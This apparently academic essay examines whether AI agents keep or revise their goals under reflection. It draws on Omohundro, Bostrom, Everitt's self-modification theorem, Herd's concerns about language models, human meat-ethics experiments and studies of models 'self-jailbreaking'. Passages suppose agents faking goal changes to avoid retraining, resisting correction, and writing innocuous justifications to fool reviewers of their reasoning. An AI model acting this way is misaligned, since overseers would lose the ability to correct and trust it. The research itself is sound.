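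The discovery of quantum physics didn't stop people from wanting warm rooms, because they think of that goal in terms of rooms and warmth, and those concepts survived. Ngo similarly expects very capable AI systems to keep concepts at many scales, not only the lowest. A language model learned its concepts from human writing, so it may be well protected against surprises in physics, but it is less obviously protected against surprises about what everyday words mean. For example, a model instructed to protect people might come to believe, after some reflection, that the word "person" covers AI agents like itself. The wording of its instructions would be unchanged, but wouldn't settle whether the model was still following them.

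## Theoretical arguments that a reasoning agent keeps its goals

An agent that can foresee a change in its goal can judge that change only by the goal it has now. A robot that wants to win chess games would see that it will win fewer if it comes to want something else, so it would try to keep its goal. If this is right, a capable agent should resist many of the changes that Herd and Ngo describe, and get better at resisting them as it gets better at predicting consequences.

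The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the argument its best-known early form. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) claimed that almost all self-improving systems would protect their utility functions from modification. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome according to how much the agent wants it. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) imagined an agent that loves books and picks up the goal of burning them, either by accident or because an arsonist suggested it. The agent would then spend its future working against everything it had wanted. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) argued that an agent can resist even a mild change, using the example of a chess robot whose owner wants it to play checkers as well. The robot would resist because it would play less chess.

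The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this tendency goal-content integrity and points out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that it applies only to final goals, the things an agent wants for their own sake. Agents change their subgoals all the time as they learn, and should. The argument therefore offers only limited reassurance about Herd's scenario. If SuperClaude decides that the user's request was only ever a subgoal, goal-content integrity gives it no reason to keep that goal.

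### When giving up a goal serves it

Omohundro and Bostrom both list cases in which an agent may have reason to change its goals. An agent may get better deals if others can inspect its goals and see that it values keeping promises for its own sake, so it may have reason to adopt that goal. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with a harsher version, in which an agent makes itself value retaliation, even when retaliating harms the agent, and shows this to its rivals to deter them. A system that has lost a war might accept a goal that preserves part of its old one if the alternative is destruction. Bostrom adds that an agent may have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. An agent may also delete part of its utility function if storing that part takes more resources than it's ever likely to be worth.

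In each of these cases, the agent approves the change on the basis of its present goal, but that goal doesn't control what happens afterwards. An agent that has made itself hate giving in to blackmail will go on hating it after there are no blackmailers left, even if something else would then serve its original goal better.

At least one of the situations that Omohundro calls rare and artificial seems fairly ordinary for AI systems in commercial use. Developers have strong preferences about a model's goals, and they retrain or withdraw models whose goals they dislike. A system that understood this might prefer a partial change to its goal over complete replacement. It might also pretend to have changed, which would preserve more of its goal if nobody could tell the difference.

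### A proof and its conditions

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, formalized the argument and found that it holds for some agents and fails for others. At every step, an agent in their model chooses an action in the world and can also change itself, either by selecting a new utility function or by directly selecting a new policy, meaning a rule that picks an action for every possible history. The model places no restrictions on these changes.

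The agent values a future by adding up the utility of each step, with later steps counting for less:

value = u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …

Here each u is between 0 and 1, and γ is a discount factor below 1. Everitt and colleagues distinguish three agents by how they fill in this sum:

- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then.
- An *ignorant* agent scores the future with its present utility function, but it predicts its later actions as if it could never modify itself.
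- A *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function, and it correctly predicts that a modified version of itself will act differently.

Their example is an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. Its utility at each step is the reward it receives for legal moves and wins. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function, by typing a command, with one that always returns 1. We can use invented numbers to compare how the three agents evaluate this command. Let γ be 0.9, so that a steady utility of *r* per step is worth 10*r* in total. Suppose the agent averages 0.6 per step while it tries to win, and would average 0.1 by its original utility function once it stopped trying.

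| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of replacing it | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | replaces it |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 | keeps it |

The hedonistic agent can change its goal so that every future step scores 1, the highest possible score. Everitt and colleagues prove that this kind of modification is always optimal for it. In the worst case, the agent then cares only about surviving to keep receiving that score, which could make it hard to stop. The ignorant agent is indifferent to changing its goal, so it may rewrite or damage itself by accident.

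Only the realistic agent preserves its goal. The theorem covers an agent whose first policy is optimal by the realistic calculation. However often it modifies itself after that, the policy it has at any later time *t* chooses actions exactly as good, by the original utility function, as the first policy would have chosen:

Q₁(history, action of policy at time *t*) = Q₁(history, action of first policy)

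Q₁ is the expected value of an action under the original utility function. The proof starts with an agent that is still acting optimally and considers adopting a policy that would choose badly after some observation. Every observation has some chance of occurring, so adopting this policy has a lower expected value than keeping the first one. The agent therefore won't adopt it, and the same reasoning applies at the next step. Bill Hibbard had earlier proved only that *some* optimal policy never modifies itself, which is true even of the ignorant agent.

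The realistic agent may still change, for instance by rewriting its code to run faster, as long as its choices remain equally good. Its new policy might also produce bad choices in situations the agent will never reach.

The proof assumes that the agent starts out acting optimally, knows what each modification would do, and has a definite utility function to judge by. Everitt and colleagues also assume that neither the agent's utility nor what it observes depends on its modifications. They describe the assumption about observations as mainly technical, but together the two assumptions exclude most of the exceptions on Omohundro's and Bostrom's lists, so the theorem covers the cases where the informal argument was already strongest. For example, an agent that wants to be compassionate has a utility function that depends on its own goals. If rivals can see an agent's goals and respond to them,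 what the agent observes next depends on how it has modified itself.

A language-model agent may resemble the ignorant agent more than the realistic one. Suppose the payroll agent shortens its notes to save space and cuts a sentence explaining that correct pay matters more than passing tests. The instance that opens the notes next week will have a slightly different goal. The agent didn't judge this change by its old goal or any other, because it didn't realize the edit would change its goal. Better foresight would help in cases like this, which are where the goal-preservation argument most strongly supports the hope that more capable agents will have more stable goals.

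However, Everitt and colleagues say that safety against self-modification is little comfort if the original goal is bad, since a realistic agent with a badly specified utility function will resist its designers when they try to correct it. They also note that the agent might rewrite the chess program to report wins that never happened, because the theorem covers changes to the utility function but not to the information the agent receives.

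### An agent that doesn't know its own goal

Unlike the chess robot, many agents can't look up their utility function. Bostrom suggests that people often let their final goals drift because they don't know precisely what those goals are. Omohundro thought the first designers of an AI system might similarly bury its goals in a complicated algorithm. He expected that once the system realized future versions of it would modify themselves, it would want to make its goals explicit first, so that later modifications would serve them. An agent that foresees such changes therefore has a reason to examine its goals as well as protect them.

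Suppose an agent thinks there is a 60% chance that its goal means X and a 40% chance that it means Y. The right act for the correct reading earns 10, and the wrong act earns 0. If it acts now, it does best to act on X:

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

If it can first settle which reading is correct, at a cost of 1, it will then earn 10 whichever reading that turns out to be:

10 − 1 = 9

The agent should examine its goal before acting, and would still benefit from doing so if the examination used up anything less than 4 units of value. It examines the goal because it wants to achieve it, and would never swap it for another.

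Whether reflection is worthwhile depends on how sure the agent already is and how reliable its reflection is. An agent that is 95% sure of X expects 9.5 from acting at once, but only 9 if it first gives up 1 to make certain. If an agent is 60% sure and its reflection finds the correct reading only 65% of the time, following the verdict earns 6.5 − 1 = 5.5, which is less than the 6 it expects from acting on its first guess. Its reflection would have to be right more than 70% of the time to be worthwhile. Bostrom mentions the standard result that free information never makes an ideal decision-maker worse off, but an agent that overrates its own reasoning isn't ideal, and it may give up value only to become confidently wrong. Asking the user is often the easiest way to settle the question, and the calculation gives no reason to prefer private reflection.

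How the agent represents its uncertainty matters too. In the example, it wants to do whatever the correct reading requires, so learning that Y is correct changes its beliefs but not its goal. A different agent might want only X at the moment but have a built-in procedure that will make it want Y if the evidence favors Y. By its present goal, an act chosen for Y has no value, so it expects 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 if it runs the procedure and 10 if it disables the procedure and always acts on X. Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent whose utility function changes as it learns will want to turn itself into one that no longer learns. A developer who hopes that an agent will improve its understanding of its goal therefore has to make correct understanding part of what the agent wants from the start.

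Finally, the calculation assumes that one of the readings is correct. If training left the goal vague, the agent can give up its 1 and settle on a definite reading, but nothing in the old goal makes acting on that reading worth 10. The goal-preservation argument doesn't help either, because the old goal doesn't favour X over Y. The agent could sincerely believe it was being faithful to its goal when it was choosing a goal.

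### Can deliberation reach a final goal?

Philosophers have a related dispute about people. Bernard Williams argued in *Internal and external reasons* that whether someone has a reason to act depends on their "subjective motivational set", meaning their existing desires and other motives. On his view, deliberation has to start from something that already moves the person. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Williams, Bernard Arthur Owen (1929–2003)* (1998) contrasts this with Kant's view that knowing that an act is right gives someone a reason to do it, whatever they desire.

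Williams thought deliberation could change the set of desires it starts from, so his view supports goal preservation less than it may seem to. *Why Prefer a System of Desires?* describes how this can happen. You may stop wanting something when you discover that the desire rested on a false belief. You may also form a new desire, which always has some connection with an old one. For instance, you might reflect on chess and checkers and realize that you prefer chess because it allows more variety. Imagination can also lead to a new desire by making vivid a possibility you hadn't properly considered.

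This can't happen to the chess robot, because its single final goal doesn't rest on any belief that a discovery could undermine, and it has no second motive from which to criticize the first. In an agent with many motives, each change has to start from a motive the agent has at the time, but no particular motive has to survive the whole series of changes. An assistant that wants to please its users might come to want clear code because clear code pleases them. It might later stop caring about pleasing people and still want clear code. (That last step requires the wish for clear code to have become independent of its origin, which Ruthenis thought an ideal agent wouldn't allow.) So Williams's account allows an agent to end up with goals very different from its original ones, but rules out a jump to a goal with no connection to the old ones.

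Williams's position remains contested. In *Recent Work on Internal and External Reasons*, John Brunero examined several newer arguments for it and concluded that none gives sufficient reason to accept it. The dispute has limited bearing on predicting what an agent will do, because even if Williams is wrong and everyone has a reason to be kind whatever they want, an agent could ignore that reason.

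Three more recent works challenge Bostrom and Omohundro directly. Wolfhart Totschnig's *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020) uses "autonomy" in the philosophical sense, the ability to decide for oneself what to pursue. The usual view in the AI literature is that a rational machine can't be autonomous in this sense, since changing its final goal would make that goal less likely to be achieved. Totschnig replies that this view relies on questionable assumptions about what goals and values are. He argues that an agent grasps its goal through its understanding of the world, so a general AI might well modify the goal as that understanding develops.

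Bostrom can accept part of this. Citing de Blanc, he allows that an agent may have to rewrite its goal when its model of the world changes, but he treats this as expressing the same goal in new terms. In de Blanc's corridor example, the agent's original goal didn't determine which description of its target cell to keep, which shows that rewriting a goal is hard to separate from changing it. When several translations fit equally well, Totschnig's argument seems stronger to me. But it gives an agent a reason to change its goal only when its concepts fail, which may never happen for many goals.

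Steve Petersen, in *Superintelligence as Superethical* (2017), is more hopeful about where such revision leads. He argues that a superintelligence that has to learn complex final goals must in effect reason about what its goals are. It would also see that there is no sharp line between one agent's goals and another's, so its reasoning about its own goals could turn out to be ethical reasoning. The first step resembles the calculation with X and Y, and it seems sound for any agent that is uncertain about its goals. The second step is weaker, because an agent can notice that the boundary between its goals and yours is blurry and still give no weight to yours, just as a person can know that there's no sharp line between neighbours and strangers and help only the neighbours. The agent would be moved by the observation only if it already cared about treating similar cases alike.

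In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2022), Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that the standard case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. One premise is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. This is plausible if intelligence means skill at finding means to given ends. The other premise, that AI will outgrow human control, seems to require general intelligence, and a generally intelligent system can think about its ends as well as its means. The two premises therefore can't be combined without changing the meaning of "intelligence".

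Bostrom had said that he meant intelligence in the narrower sense of skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares normally about his future suffering unless it will happen on a Tuesday. We may call this man irrational, but he could still plan very well. Bostrom adds that even if certain moral truths motivated everyone who fully understood them, a powerful system might lack the ability to understand them fully. Müller and Cannon can answer that a system with such gaps might not be capable enough to escape control.

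The central question is whether being able to think about its final goal gives an agent any tendency to revise it. These philosophers try to show that a capable agent could revise its final goal, but even if they succeed, they won't have shown that it would. The orthogonality thesis doesn't answer the question either, because it concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how long an agent keeps the goal it has.

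### Reasons to expect stability in language models

Developers don't give language models a utility function to look up, so the theorem about realistic agents doesn't apply to them directly. Herd considers several other reasons to think a language model's goals might survive reflection.

Training penalizes an agent that abandons its task, but Herd doubts how far this generalizes. He adds that training on long tasks also builds the habit of asking what each subgoal serves, so developers who wanted to discourage reflection on top-level goals would have to do so without damaging that habit. And training on thousands of different tasks teaches a model to persist with whatever goal it has been given, not to be loyal to a particular one. A model that had argued itself into a new goal might therefore pursue it just as doggedly.

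Developers can also supervise the reasoning. Herd describes having a fresh instance of the model review an agent's plans, partly to look for changes to its goals, before the agent acts or updates its memory. This seems useful because a conclusion that is never saved to memory can't last beyond the task. He expects such checks to delay problems but not prevent them permanently. They cost money, developers may implement them badly, and a sufficiently capable agent would realize its reasoning was being read and might write harmless-sounding justifications for decisions it had reached in some other way.

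Another reason for optimism is that an agent with good values may endorse them. If you ask an honest and kind agent whether it would like to become less honest, it will judge the proposal by honesty and kindness and turn it down. This applies the goal-preservation argument to a whole character. Herd's main answer is that language models lack the brain mechanisms that keep kind people kind. Herd also worries that a model could still understand niceness and yet conclude that niceness isn't what it is actually pursuing. He wonders whether a nice model is better compared to a brilliant and highly unusual child who grew up in a cult than to a pleasant ten-year-old who can be trusted to become a pleasant adult.

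Self-endorsement also protects a value only if that value influences the judgement. In a model with the patchwork of narrow drives that Mallen and Shlegeris describe, the drive that shapes its answers about ethics may not be the one that shapes its code. Such a model could sincerely endorse honesty in a conversation about its character without this making it any more likely to stay honest in other contexts.

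A model might also look for its top-level goal, find none, and carry on as before. Herd grants that this could be reasonable, because letting goals come and go as circumstances prompt them is already a way of ranking them by strength. He doubts that it would last once someone told the agent to pursue a goal as well as possible. But people already write instructions like that, and an agent can follow one until the job is done without wanting to keep the goal afterward. Herd's objection holds only if the agent interprets "as well as possible" as having no limit in time or scope.

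### How reflection could fix a goal in place

Herd also thinks that reflection could end a period in which goals change easily. He compares a current model, which takes on whatever goal the user suggests, to a liquid that might turn solid. An agent that wants to make paperclips and collect stamps can't put its full effort into both. Once it realizes that its goals compete for its time, it also sees that it could fail at any of them because another displaces it. If it cares about them at all, it now has a reason to decide which matter most and to make sure its later self sticks to the decision. To do this, it needs some understanding of how its own mind works and enough memory to influence what it does later.

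The goal would then have reflective stability, meaning that the agent would keep it even if it could examine and change it. Herd once hoped that a system would reach this point early, while it was still less capable than people, and lock in the goals its developers had stated. He now considers that order of events unlikely. An agent has good reason to check that it has the right goal before binding its future self to it, and the check could start the inquiry that worries him. The agent would then lock in whatever it concluded, and it might even settle on whatever it happened to be doing at the time.

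In Omohundro's account, too, the agent first clarifies its goals and then protects them. A developer would want the agent to be easy to correct while it understands its goals poorly and hard to shift once it understands them well, but nothing in either account ensures that the agent will understand its goals well before it starts protecting them. Herd thinks developers might arrange a better order by training a model mainly to follow instructions and then instructing it to work out how to keep its alignment stable. In his session, Opus 4.1 came up, more or less unprompted, with the idea of preventing its future self from reinterpreting its goals. This shows that a 2025 model can have the idea, but not that it could act on it. An agent with frozen weights could do so mainly through its notes, which a developer can delete.

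In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which describes the character it wants the model to have and which it uses in training. Anthropic explains its reasons throughout because it wants Claude to understand the values in the document and ideally to agree with them. It invites Claude to question and challenge them, and asks to hear about it if Claude disagrees after real reflection. Anthropic hopes Claude will reach a reflective equilibrium, a state in which it has examined its core values carefully and finds that it endorses them. It argues that values someone has examined and made their own hold up better under pressure than imposed values, which are brittle and easy to rationalize away.

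Anthropic is betting that reflection will stabilize good values, and the evidence for this comes mostly from people. Anthropic acknowledges that training Claude on its constitution shapes Claude's opinion of that document, so it doesn't treat Claude's agreement as strong evidence that the company chose the right values.

The constitution supplements Claude's endorsement of its values with a short list of things Claude must never do, such as helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties. Claude must hold to these prohibitions even when it can't immediately refute an argument for breaking them, including an argument of its own. Anthropic also wants Claude to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight of AI, without that priority depending on Claude's reasoning from its other values. Claude may object openly or decline to take part, but it should not resist correction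 by deception or sabotage. The design therefore encourages Claude to reflect on most of its values while trying to prevent that reflection from changing a few commitments. It is uncertain whether training can achieve this, because the same model that reasons about its values also has to recognize when a conclusion would violate one of those commitments.

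## Evidence from humans on reflection, culture and conduct

Humans are the one clear case of minds that were shaped by selection and then began to reason about their own aims. Anthropic's hope that examined values will hold firm draws on what people are like, and so does much of Herd's worry that a language model's values won't. A few researchers have also measured what people do after they reflect.

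### Motives that natural selection didn't predict

In a May 2026 post, Mallen said that the behavioral selection model leaves out reflection, and he also compared AI systems with people. Selection among human ancestors helps explain some motives. People differ in how much they seek status, how curious they are and how willing they are to take risks, and these differences still affect who starts a company or goes into research. But Mallen thinks a huge amount of human motivation comes instead from cultural evolution, in which ideas, habits and values spread from person to person, change along the way, and displace others. An idea can spread because it is easy to teach or because admired people hold it, whether or not it helps anyone have children.

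Natural selection favours genes that lead to more surviving descendants, yet many people who could afford to raise several children choose to have one or none. Someone who knew only what selection had favoured would hardly have expected this.

Vegetarianism is another example, and it has the advantage that researchers have counted meals. Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer are philosophers who study whether teaching ethics changes what students eat. More than half of the 15 graduate teaching assistants who worked on their first experiment, which Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) describe in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, were practising vegetarians. In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023), they estimate that only about 4% of students in introductory philosophy courses at the same university were. Genes are a very unlikely explanation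 for a gap that size. The teaching assistants had spent years among philosophers, where arguments against eating meat are common and so are people who act on them. (The numbers are small, and people who find such arguments appealing may be more likely to go on to graduate school in philosophy.)

Selection probably still plays a part, because concern for suffering animals may have evolved long ago, and culture may only have directed it at the animals people eat. Mallen's comparison holds even if culture created no new motives, provided that nobody could have predicted the result from what selection favoured.

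Culture also combines reflection with other influences on behavior. One person may have become a vegetarian through reasoning, while another copied a friend or was raised that way. Finding out what reflection contributes requires giving people an argument and observing what they do next.

### A class on the ethics of eating meat

Two of the three philosophers, Cokelet and Singer, predicted that students would buy less meat after studying the arguments against eating it, which Singer is famous for making. The third, Schwitzgebel, predicted no detectable change.

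The first experiment involved 1,332 students in four large courses at the University of California, Riverside. For one week, about half the discussion groups discussed the ethics of eating meat and the rest discussed giving to charity. Students in the meat groups read a ten-page article in which James Rachels argues that enjoying the taste of meat doesn't justify the suffering of factory-farmed animals. They then discussed it for fifty minutes with a teaching assistant. They could also watch an eleven-minute video that included footage from factory farms.

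About a week later, the students answered an anonymous questionnaire. The researchers also obtained receipts for 13,642 campus food purchases by 495 of the students, who didn't know anyone would look at the receipts. The second experiment, in autumn 2019, used the same article with 730 students and compared their purchases with those of students who weren't taking the courses. The table counts only purchases of at least $4.99, which leaves out most snacks.

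| Group | Agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical | Purchases containing meat |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, meat ethics | 43% after | 52% before, 45% after |
| First experiment, charity | 29% after | 52% before, 52% after |
| Second experiment, meat ethics | 37% before, 54% after | 51% before, 42% after |
| Second experiment, not in the courses | not asked | 52% before, 53% after |

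So Schwitzgebel's prediction was wrong, at least for this topic. Hardly anyone gave up meat altogether. In the first experiment, only one student's receipts looked like a conversion, so the fall came from many students each eating a little less meat.

In the first experiment, the teaching assistants chose their topics and everyone who taught the meat groups was a vegetarian, so students may have been following a person they liked rather than an argument. In the second experiment, most of the teaching assistants ate meat, and their students' meat purchases fell by about as much as those of students with vegetarian teachers. The researchers also sent students in the first experiment $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant. In each group, 10% of those who used the voucher bought a meal without meat, but only a third of the students used it, so this test could easily have missed a small effect.

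The second experiment also tested the video by showing it to half of the groups. The video had no detectable effect on students' opinions, but meat purchases fell from 51% to 37% among students who saw it, and only from 50% to 47% among those who didn't. The smaller drop was not statistically significant, although the same students showed a barely significant decline when purchases of all sizes were counted. The video seems to have changed what students bought but not what they thought, though this result is tentative because the receipts covered only 113 students.

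In the first experiment, the effect lasted for at least several weeks and showed no sign of fading. In the second, the pandemic prevented Schwitzgebel and colleagues from following students for longer. They describe a similar experiment at Occidental College, where Jalil and colleagues taught economics students about meat's effects on health and the climate. Meat fell from about 58% to 54% of those students' purchases, then gradually returned to roughly its old level by the end of the year. However, in a later analysis of more than 100,000 meals over three years, Jalil and colleagues found a reduction of 5.6 percentage points with no sign of reversal. A single lesson may therefore have effects that last for years.

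Lighter efforts at persuasion have done worse. Haile, Jalil and colleagues (2021), in *Changing Hearts and Plates*, gave students pamphlets about animal welfare, tracked about 200,000 meals, and found no significant long-term effect overall. Mathur, Peacock and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness of a theory-informed documentary to reduce consumption of meat*, tested a 20-minute documentary in three randomized experiments and found that even very large changes in what people intended to eat didn't change what they ate.

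### What students thought and what they bought

The data give little support to the idea that the class changed students' minds and that they then acted on their new opinion. In the first experiment, the correlation between agreeing that factory-farmed meat is unethical and the share of purchases containing meat was only −0.13, so students' stated opinions accounted for less than 2% of the variation in how much meat they bought. In the second, students who agreed that eating such meat is unethical still bought meat in 35% of their larger purchases, compared with 50% for the others. Those who said they would eat it at most once a week for the next month bought it 32% of the time.

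Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest other ways the class could have affected what students chose in the cafeteria. It may have led a student who had thought for years that eating meat was wrong to make a definite plan for lunch. Another student may have found ham less appealing afterwards, without changing his beliefs or plans. Neither student would need to change their answer to the question about ethics.

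Other people's behaviour also seems to matter a lot, and may account for much of an argument's effect when people hear it in a group. At the end of each class in the second experiment, students could anonymously pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. Overall, 39% did, but the rate ranged from 5% to 79% across groups. One teaching assistant reported that a student stood up and announced they would pledge, which seemed to encourage the others.

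Arguments can also push people away from the conclusion they support. The charity groups read an article in which Singer argues that it is unethical to spend money on luxuries when that money could save a life. Afterwards, those students were less likely than students in the meat groups to say they planned to avoid spending a lot on luxuries. They may have resented the challenge or realized how much they would have to give up.

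### Do ethicists behave better?

*The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) compared 198 ethicists with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other fields on eight matters, including voting, giving to charity, keeping in touch with one's mother and answering students' emails. The ethicists held stricter views on some of these, notably eating meat and giving to charity, but they didn't behave significantly better on any of them. This is evidence against the view that reflection steadily improves people's conduct, because professional ethicists should then behave better than their colleagues.

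Much of this evidence relied on professors' reports of their own behaviour, which are a poor guide to how they act. According to BioEdge, a bioethics news site, the researchers checked by emailing professors. Ethicists answered 62% of the emails and non-philosophers 58%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Professors who claimed to answer at least 98% of students' emails answered 64% of the researchers' emails. In *The Behavior of Ethicists*, Schwitzgebel and Rust add that ethicists were no more likely than other professors to act in line with their own stated views. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason*, Rust and Schwitzgebel (2013) see these results as a challenge to the idea that intellectual reasoning has much influence on moral behaviour.

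These studies compare groups of people who chose their careers, so they can't show how studying ethics affected them. People may take up ethics because they find it hard to act well, and might have behaved worse without it. But these studies' results still need to be reconciled with the cafeteria findings.

One explanation is that people mostly behave as well as those around them. An ethicist's colleagues keep eating meat whatever she publishes, while a student who has just heard classmates speak against meat may get a new idea of what is normal. This explanation fits the pledges well. The philosopher Eddy Nahmias proposed another explanation, that professors are settled in their ways and any change philosophy was going to cause in them happened when they were students. That seems less convincing for meat. If philosophers had changed their diet as students and kept to it, they should now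 eat less meat than other professors, but they report eating about as much.

The findings may also conflict less than they seem to. On a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, a comparison of 198 people with 167 has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. A survey of that size would usually miss an effect as small as the seven points in the first experiment's receipts. A large effect on every measure that Schwitzgebel and Rust tried would be harder to miss, so a career of moral reflection probably doesn't greatly change people's conduct. It does seem to change their opinions, or at least the opinions they express.

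### Are people harder to move than models?

Herd would expect people to change slowly. He thinks a person's values work like value estimates in reinforcement learning, which predict future reward. When someone considers a new goal, the brain predicts how rewarding it would be, and that prediction influences whether they adopt it. An argument has to pass this check before it changes what a person does. Herd thinks language models have no such check.

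The meat experiments fit this account, but they don't suggest that the check favours kindness. A student who accepts that factory farming is cruel still expects to enjoy the chicken. The mechanisms Herd describes may keep a kind child kind, but they can also keep people doing what they have come to think is wrong. Human empathy doesn't reliably keep people decent either. Schwitzgebel and Rust examined, among other things, membership of the Nazi party in 1930s Germany, and found that ethicists were no less likely to have been members than other professors.

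If he is right about language models, the human studies could underestimate how much reasoning can change them. A model has no appetite for food to compete with its conclusion. Its conclusion also remains available to it while it works, whereas a student buying lunch may not have thought about Rachels for days. But a model with many separate, narrow drives could show the same gap between opinion and conduct as the students. We can't tell from studies of people which of these factors matters more.

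### Does the comparison with evolution work?

The alignment researcher Quintin Pope rejects all comparisons between human evolution and AI training. His *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) is mainly a reply to people who expect an AI system's abilities to grow so suddenly that methods for aligning it stop working. They often point out that human abilities grew rapidly once culture developed. Pope replies that this happened because evolution has two levels. A brain learns throughout its owner's life, and at a conservative two updates per second it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation. Evolution makes only one in that time, by slightly changing which genes are common. Before culture, death wiped out everything the brain had learned. Pope estimates that if culture saves even one part in 10,000 of that learning, it still advances about 100,000 times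 faster than genes do.

Developers don't train AI systems the way evolution shaped humans. They adjust one large model's weights directly, and they don't run billions of steps of learning from scratch and then delete the result. Pope applies the same reasoning to values. Everyone alive today learned what they want in the modern world, so he describes modern humans as a fresh training run. On this view, evolution didn't train people in one environment and then deploy them in ours. He thinks learning within a single lifetime is a much better guide to AI training than evolution is.

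This objection works well against one popular argument, that evolution "trained" humans to have children but they ended up wanting other things, so an AI system will end up wanting something other than its reward. Evolution could only shape how the brain learns, while reinforcement learning changes the computations that choose a model's actions. The gap between human desires and reproductive success is therefore very weak evidence of how far a model's motivations will be from its reward when training ends.

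Mallen's comparison is about what happens later, and it mostly holds. Every animal with a brain has the two levels that Pope describes, but only humans have moved so far from what selection favoured, which suggests that culture made much of the difference. Critics of Pope's essay pointed out that other animals pass on some of what they learn, for example when their young imitate them. Nobody knows quite why human culture developed so much further, so it is hard to rule out something similar happening with AI. If learning within a lifetime is the right comparison, the meat experiments are a small example. Some twenty years of reward had shaped the students' tastes and values, and a week's reading and discussion changed what they bought.

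A deployed model instance that can't leave notes for later instances is in some ways like Pope's animal without culture. Pope allowed that AI systems might one day seek out their own training data, which he called vaguely similar to human culture, but he expected alignment methods mostly to keep working. His calculation gives no reason to expect note-taking to cause a sudden leap, because a developer uses far more computation to train a model than one instance uses on a task.

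In human culture, arguments had to persuade people who differed from one another, and many people who heard arguments against eating meat ate it anyway. But instances of one AI model share the same weights, so an argument that convinces one may convince most of the others.

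## Experiments that compare a model with and without reasoning

Many current language models have a setting that turns the chain of thought on or off without changing the weights. Researchers can therefore ask a model the same questions from the same starting state, with and without reasoning. If the two sets of answers differ by more than chance would explain, the reasoning caused the difference.

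Most of these experiments use requests that a model should refuse. Refusal is a small part of a model's behavior and very different from choosing goals. But it is easy to score, and these requests create a conflict between the model's trained dispositions to help and to avoid harm. The experiments can therefore show whether reasoning changes which of two existing motives the model acts on.

### Reasoning past a recognized harm

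In October 2025, two research groups described reasoning models (models trained to write a chain of thought before answering) that identified a request as harmful and then reasoned their way to helping anyway. Both groups called this self-jailbreaking. In an ordinary jailbreak, a user tricks a model into bypassing its safety training, whereas here the model's own reasoning has that effect.

Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, gave 313 plainly harmful requests, with no attempt at trickery, to open models already trained to reason about mathematics, science or code. These models gave harmful answers 60% to 95% of the time, while the models they were built from did so less than 5% of the time. In 20% to 60% of the reasoning models' harmful answers, depending on the model, the chain of thought contained at least one sentence giving a reason to comply, such as a guess that the user had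 a harmless purpose.

The models could still recognize harmful requests. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the model also wrote that the request was harmful or illegal. When Yong and Bach asked whether each request was safe, the models classified 95% to 99% of them correctly.

The jump from 5% to 60% or more doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because training had also changed the weights. Yong and Bach therefore examined the activations (the numbers that pass between layers) of s1.1-7B, a model whose developers had trained it on only 1,000 worked problems. They found one direction in the activations that tracks the model's tendency to comply and another that tracks its estimate of how harmful the request is. After the model had read a harmful request, but before it wrote anything, the compliance measure was already high. In the model it was built from, the same measure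 was strongly negative. So a good part of the change was in place before the reasoning started.

One of Yong and Bach's tests did hold the weights fixed. In 102 cases they had labeled by hand, they took a sentence that argued for complying and had the model rewrite it until it no longer did, keeping everything before it the same. The original sentences raised the compliance reading by 3.1 on average and lowered the harm reading by 2.9, while the replacements hardly changed either. In a separate test, they artificially raised the harm reading just after a sentence that argued for complying, and the model refused more often. Together these results connect the sentence to the answer, but only indirectly, through the internal readings.

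*When Models Outthink Their Safety* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used 2,000 prompts from a jailbreak benchmark. Some of these prompts, unlike Yong and Bach's, were meant to mislead the model. The study divided each chain of thought into stages of identifying a risk, analysing it, and deciding how to respond. In nearly 80% of the unsafe answers analysed, the chain of thought had identified the risk before the model answered. For DeepSeek-R1, the figure was 93.7%.

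In 57% to 59% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the model decided that adding a warning would be enough. In most of the rest, it reinterpreted the user's purpose as harmless. Mao and colleagues describe all of these as a model overriding its own safety judgement, which seems too strong for the cases involving warnings. A model that notices a risk and decides a warning is enough may be judging badly without overriding its safety judgement. Their figures also don't show whether the same model would have complied without reasoning.

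*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports that reasoning models became less safe only when the chain of thought was turned on. But *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), which tested models against users trying to get around the models' safety training, found that reasoning made Qwen3-32B less safe and the GPT-OSS models safer.

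Fairly small amounts of training can also change how reasoning affects a model's answers. Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B with 50 examples of reasoning about safety added to its 1,000 worked problems. It then refused more than 95% of harmful requests and did as well as before on mathematics and science. About 37% of its safe answers still followed a chain of thought that contained a self-jailbreaking sentence, so the model continued to produce such reasoning, but the reasoning mostly no longer led it to comply.

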